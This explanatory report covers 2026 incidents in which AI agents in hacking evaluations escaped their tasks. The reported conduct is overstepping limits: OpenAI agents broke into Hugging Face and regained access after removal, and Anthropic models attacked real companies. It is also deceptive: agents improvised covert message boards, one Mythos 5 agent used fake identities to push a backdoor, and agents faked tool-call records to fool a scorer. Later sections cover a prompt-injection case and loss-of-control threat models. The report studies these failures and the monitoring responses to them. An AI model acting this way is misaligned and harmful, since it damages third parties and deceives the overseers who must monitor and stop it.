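OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to develop a working attack on software with a known flaw. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate with one another.

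OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **26 June.** Agents gained administrator access to an internal service that many of them shared.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
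- **4 and 5 July.** The agents' activity made the service fail, which set off another alert. Responders discovered the takeover, took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. By the next day agents had reached the internet and set up a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
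- **19 and 20 July.** An alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, which connected its agents to the break-in.

OpenAI does not explain the decision to continue on 27 June. Agents in a hacking test are bound to produce suspicious activity, which may have made the alert look less serious than it was. Even after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

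Some staff saw the behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, and responders investigated it two weeks before. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely intruders nine days after the break-in began, a week after Hugging Face had cut off their access. By then the agents had run commands on 41 of the units that operate Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

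The alert that finally exposed them concerned agents taking over parts of OpenAI's research systems, not Hugging Face. The tool raised it at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gave themselves a new administrator account.

### AISI: three days, then one hour

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs.

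Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The run lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find.

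On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's network, and nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

The maintainer rejected the code before it could do any harm. Unlike the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, this person was protecting a real project and reading a stranger's contribution. AISI found no real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers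 in UK cyber test*.

### Anthropic: a search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The news site Forkast reported that the company also paused all its hacking evaluations that day.

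An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, staff came across those transcripts while collecting records for METR and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

All four happened in exercises that the same outside company had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A single copy of Claude worked alone in each run:

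- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
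- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is reassuring about runs that reached the internet, but the search would have missed misbehaviour that left no signs of internet access. Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence that the method works, because staff already knew about them.

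According to Anthropic, the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alert.

### Where the time went

A delay consists of the time before anyone notices and the time someone then takes to stop the agents. In the table, OpenAI's delays start at the takeover of the shared service in June and the agents' return to the internet in July.

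| Case | Before anyone noticed | From noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | About a day | Eight days, after an outage |
| OpenAI, July | Eleven and a half days | Five and a half hours |
| AISI | Up to three days | Within an hour |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | About seven months | The run was long over |

Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents all involved a lack of monitoring. That fits Anthropic's case and largely fits AISI's, but not OpenAI's in June, when a monitor raised an alert within about a day and responders correctly identified its source. A faster monitor would have made little difference if the people on call had given the same advice.

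### Cooperation that nobody had planned

About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, according to METR, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of the first message.

Some agents acted as organisers. One sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. An agent working alone could not have run some of these experiments, because it would have had no way to use the results afterwards.

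The result resembled a multi-agent system with several orchestrators, except that no developer had set it up. When a developer sets up a team of agents, software can check each order that one agent passes to another. Here the developer didn't know the team existed, and someone reading a single transcript would have seen only one agent's part in the plan.

METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, the requests worked much like prompt injection, except that they came from other agents instead of an attacker.

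OpenAI believes its models started using improvised channels because it had trained them to work together through an official collaboration tool, and they generalised from this. In one training run that it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as an agent sharing data it shouldn't have, rose sharply.

Agents can cooperate without running at the same time. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model found material the July attackers had left behind and used it to regain administrator access on 19 July. Stopping an agent is therefore not enough if its notes and accounts remain. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four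 incidents.

### Can reviewers trust the transcripts?

Many of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter their own records to fool an automated scorer. They assumed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so that the record showed one command when another had run.

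The faked entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would be harder to find. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two were describing different runs or logs.

METR's review had limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how well the company had detected or handled the incident. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a deceptive code change without making the deception clear. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have detected any.

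A false explanation in an accurate transcript can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from July. Monitors that reviewed the model's *chain of thought* (the text it writes while working out what to do) after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the hacking filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. Auto mode's reviewer would have blocked only two, even though it never sees the agent's explanations. Anthropic ran all these tests itself, after it knew what to look for.

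Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In September they withdrew that judgement and wrote that they should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed.

### Why did the agents go so far?

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A persistent agent with no permitted solution has a reason to keep looking for one that isn't permitted. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

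In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. In others, the agent went beyond its task even though it had everything it needed to succeed within it. In a separate analysis of hacking tests, AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time.

Missing instructions are another partial explanation. AISI had not told its agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, and Anthropic's prompts did not list which systems were part of the exercise. Clearer limits might have stopped Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI saw a similar effect in preliminary experiments, where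 the software and instructions that normally surround its models in Codex cut their tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI's agents, however, did have an instruction in ExploitGym to use only the intended flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it.

Anthropic now emphasises two faults in the models themselves. *Recklessness* is a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. If Mythos 5 had sincerely believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence of the real internet should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic added such evidence to the transcript and reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.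 Fresh copies of the model that saw individual tool results without the rest of the run were also much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

The research model that stopped its attack had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and had wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped once it recognised the error, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the transcript, so the example is less encouraging than it seems.

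The October follow-ups to the UK incident support the idea that the models' justifications are unreliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in a simulation. A model that called its targets simulated would be correct in this setting, so the researchers also examined the model's reasons and asked it directly about the consequences. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets weren't real, and it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend counting harmful behaviour in a test as evidence against a model even if the model writes that it is being tested.

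Anthropic's October assessment called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Newer models did better in Anthropic's September recreation of one of its own incidents, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the newer models just recognise tests more often, their lower rates are weak evidence of how they would behave in real work.

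The two companies also reached different conclusions about training. OpenAI found that its research model cheated and tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on, and that this behaviour was sometimes rewarded. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some training transcripts, but such reasoning did not become more common during training, and the company could not identify a single cause.

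Impossible tasks are probably the best explanation for why agents began to look for a way out, and configuration errors explain how Claude reached real companies. Neither explains why so many agents carried on after recognising that they were breaking a rule or might hurt someone. Recklessness is a more convincing explanation for that, although it is partly just a name for the behaviour.

### What changed

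OpenAI now also monitors its models' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts now page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, they would have stopped the runs by about 13:00 on 19 July, before the agents read the stored secrets.

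OpenAI says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, so the more important change may be that staff now need a reason to let a run continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

AISI is building monitors that can block an action during a test. It now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has increased its monitoring and set conditions for outside companies that test its unreleased models without the hacking filters. Its own pre-release tests now include an exercise with no permitted solution, because earlier tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

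### Outside investigations and regulators

METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. AISI also plans to have METR review its incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, and it wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases.

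US Representative Ted Lieu said in August that AISI's disclosure made it more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, according to Forkast.

The European Commission has gone further with its questions but has not opened a formal investigation. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

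## Could failures like these grow into a catastrophe?

AI agents have not yet caused a catastrophe. Most of the failures described so far hurt one user or company, and people eventually contained the larger ones. Future failures could be worse in two ways. Agents could damage thousands of systems at once while people kept control and could still repair them, or people could lose control of the agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, uses *loss of control* for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

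Today's failures could grow into a catastrophe if many copies of one model made the same mistake at once, if harmful instructions spread from agent to agent, or if capable agents acted against outside systems in pursuit of a task faster than people could respond. Shared mistakes and spreading instructions would probably cause a very large accident. Fast, capable agents are the main reason some researchers expect loss of control.

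### Many copies make the same mistake

Suppose the world's agents take 10 million actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, for an average of 100 harmful actions a day. If these failures are independent, about four happen each hour, scattered across different users and kinds of system, and 20 or more happen in the same hour less than once in 5,000 years. Each victim can restore a backup or call a hosting company that has few other emergencies that day.

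A shared flaw can produce the same average number of harmful actions in a much more dangerous pattern. Suppose one flaw causes all the harm and appears only under unusual conditions, on one day in 100. For the average to stay at 100 harmful actions a day, 10,000 must occur on that day, perhaps within the same hour and on the same kind of database. A developer who watched for 30 days would have a 74% chance of seeing no harm, and might think this system safer than one with 100 small accidents a day.

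Safeguards can also fail together. An automated reviewer that misses 10% of dangerous actions would stop about 9,000 of those 10,000 if its mistakes were random. But it could miss all of them if the flaw led to a kind of action it doesn't recognize as dangerous. Claude Code uses the same reviewing model for everyone by default, so such a failure could affect many users at once.

For this to become a catastrophe, four things would have to happen:

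1. **Many copies of a model do similar work with similar access.** This is already normal.
2. **The copies make the same choice in the same situation.** Researchers have seen this in experiments.
3. **One event, such as a software update, puts thousands of copies in that situation together.** This is conjecture.
4. **The safeguards miss the error, and the damage exceeds what people can repair.** This is conjecture too.

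The best evidence for the second step comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments with groups of agents. Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might add up to bad results for the whole system. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, reports that agents built on the same model made very similar key decisions, which caused congestion when they competed. It also reports that the agents arrived at coordinated prices by watching public signals, without talking to each other.

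Agents can also become more alike by copying one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this conformity bias, and distinguishes it from "monoculture collapse", in which agents fail together because their models are similar. Both may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes one of OpenAI's agents justifying the attack with the words "peers doing it". None of the roughly 1,200 agents involved alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). If each agent had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, independently of the others, at least one almost certainly would have. So the agents' silence had a common cause, which could have been their training, their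 instructions or the influence of the group.

There is much less evidence of correlated failures in released products, and in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also described it as limited. The nearest example is a few reports in July that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, apparently through the same mistake with a temporary folder. The reports involved only a handful of users, not thousands. Copies of a model work on different projects with different instructions, which should keep many flaws from appearing everywhere at once. However, a pattern is recorded only if someone notices it, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September United Nations brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

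Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. If a developer first gave a new model to 1% of users, the flaw in the example above would cause about 100 harmful actions instead of 10,000. But a one-week trial would have only a 7% chance of including the day the flaw appears.

### Harmful instructions spread between agents

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without further help from its author. A planted instruction could in principle do the same if each agent that obeyed it also passed it on. The Cline case of February 2026 is the best-documented example of one planted instruction reaching many machines, although it did not spread like a worm.

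Cline is a coding tool, and its developers had set up a Claude agent to sort the problem reports that users submit. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could also run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and Krebs on Security (2026) together give this sequence:

- **21 December 2025.** Cline put the agent to work.
- **1 January 2026.** Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately reported that planted text could take control of it. Cline did not act on the report.
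- **28 January.** An attacker filed a problem report with an instruction hidden in it, according to the security firm grith.ai.
- **9 February.** Khan made the weakness public. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the agent and began replacing its credentials. But someone deleted the wrong token, so an exposed one that allowed the holder to publish new versions of Cline still worked.
- **17 February.** An unknown person used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. About eight hours later Cline had published a clean version and cancelled the token.

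Krebs on Security reported that thousands of systems received OpenClaw this way, with full access and without their owners' consent. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected could be different, because one person can download a program several times and automated systems also download programs. Cline gave no number.

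The damage was small. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code and no sign that anyone had taken user data. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also rated the overall impact as low. The damage was limited largely by the attacker's choice, since the attacker could have used the same token to deliver something destructive to the same machines.

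Cline has since dropped the agent, and says any future automation of this kind will have read access but won't be able to run commands. It no longer keeps long-lived publishing tokens, and staff who replace a credential must now check that the old one no longer works. When it published its account, it was also setting up a formal process for handling reports like Khan's.

The case shows less about spread between agents than the number of machines suggests. One agent's mistake exposed a credential, but a person published the bad version, and ordinary software distribution carried it to the machines. The new copies of OpenClaw are not known to have passed anything on. Elsewhere, agents have passed on instructions only in small ways. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* gave another agent rules that contained planted instructions, and agents in the UK institute's test left instructions for other AI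 systems to find. Nobody has publicly documented this kind of spread sustaining itself among agents in ordinary use.

Whether such a chain would keep going depends on how many new agents each affected agent reaches and persuades. If the average is 0.5, a chain that starts with one agent affects about two in total. If the average is 0.9, the total is about ten. If the average is above one, the chain can grow until it runs out of vulnerable agents or people stop it.

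Published attack rates give a rough idea of where that threshold lies. In OpenAI's tests, attacks hidden in retrieved material succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time. At that rate, each affected agent would have to put the message in front of about 480 others to keep the outbreak going. Johann Rehberger achieved a 60% success rate against Claude Code after studying it, and at that rate two would be enough. The real thresholds would be higher, because these rates measure how often agents obeyed an instruction, not how often they also passed it on. Some agents do have access to large audiences. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, according to Krebs on Security, though many of them may never have read a given post.

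*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists network effects among seven factors that can make groups of agents dangerous. Others include information that only some agents have, and goals or abilities that arise in a group but not in its members. The report sorts the failures into three kinds: agents can fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude when they shouldn't. The Cline case involved none of the three and shows that a single badly placed agent can do a lot of damage without complicated group behaviour.

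### Agents act faster than people respond

Agents can already outpace the people responsible for them during ordinary work. In February, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox anyway. According to Krebs on Security, Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

An inbox is a small loss. The steps from there to a catastrophe get less certain as they go on:

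| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Agents attack outside systems to finish a task | Happened in several developers' tests |
| They do damage before anyone stops them | Happened at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI |
| They regain access after people remove them | Happened at OpenAI in July |
| They run copies of themselves where the developer can't reach them | Conjecture |
| They control so much that nobody can stop them | Conjecture |

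*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines the last two steps. In the first, a group of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. In the second, billions of copies, by then more capable than people, take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government.

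Running independently is much harder than regaining access. OpenAI's agents used computers and models that OpenAI was paying for and could switch off. An agent that had left would need somewhere to run, money or stolen access to keep running there, and a way to survive attempts to remove it. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not yet reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, and that agents lacked the endurance that loss of control would require. The finding about endurance is already dated, because within months one agent in the UK institute's test had worked for 34 hours. But working for 34 hours in a test is still far from surviving for months while people try to shut the agent down.

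One agent refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", according to Axios, but it kept using access it shouldn't have had.

### How likely is loss of control?

Christiano gave one of the most alarming recent estimates. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by predicting "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that even a US president who wanted to stop them would be powerless. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board just before the lectures.

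In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers go ahead at full speed. His argument has three parts:

- There may be a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He means systems much better than people at almost everything.
- Developers would quite likely lose control of such systems at some point during their rapid improvement.
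- Slowing down at that stage would be hard, because the companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing the systems or the methods for building them.

He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms now, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

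These are one expert's judgements, and the 10% figure cannot be derived from the incidents of 2026. The estimate for the coming year depends heavily on the chance that superintelligence arrives in that time, which the expert puts at a third. Someone who put it at 3% but accepted the rest of the argument would estimate roughly a tenth of the risk. That person would have less reason to stop algorithm research immediately, but just as much reason to improve security.

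Other researchers see the incidents as ordinary security failures. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that harmful shortcuts were to be expected because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They want companies to be legally liable for the damage, and think that talk of uncontrollable agents draws attention away from the people who built them. They also warn against reading agents' messages as evidence of human-like intentions. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar complaint about a popular account that called the agents "civilizations". But Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers need much better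 tests and sandboxes.

This explanation fits much of what happened. Companies left internet connections open, ran tests without monitoring them and let a run continue after an alert. Cline ignored a warning for more than a month. Yet when its team rushed to replace its tokens, it deleted the wrong one, which shows that a known remedy works only if people apply it correctly. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it is less effective at preventing the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for losses far greater than its own worth and courts could do little after an AI takeover.

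A related argument is that the agents never had aims of their own. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." An OpenAI spokesperson said that the UK institute's tests did not reflect ordinary use.

The agents' goals mostly came from their tasks, but their methods often broke the rules of those tasks. An agent doesn't need a goal of its own to do great harm if it will use any method that helps it finish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research,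 told Scientific American that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent such behaviour "and they still can't do it". Meta had by then disclosed a case of its own, in which a model given internet access by mistake exploited a weakness at another company.

Still, the incidents don't show agents seeking power for its own sake or trying to survive after their tasks ended, which is their largest difference from Christiano's scenario. Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. That is harder to describe as simply doing the assigned task, but the group was still mostly trying to solve the test.

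The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes a position between these. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system rather than in a laboratory. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and warned against taking that uncertainty as a sign of safety.

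The security critics explain better how agents got out in 2026, but their explanation is little help in predicting what much more capable agents would do with the same opportunity. Better monitoring, stronger sandboxes and tighter control of credentials would help whichever view is right. The main disagreement is over whether those measures can keep up if development continues at its present speed. Christiano thinks they can't, and would stop work on algorithms until they do.
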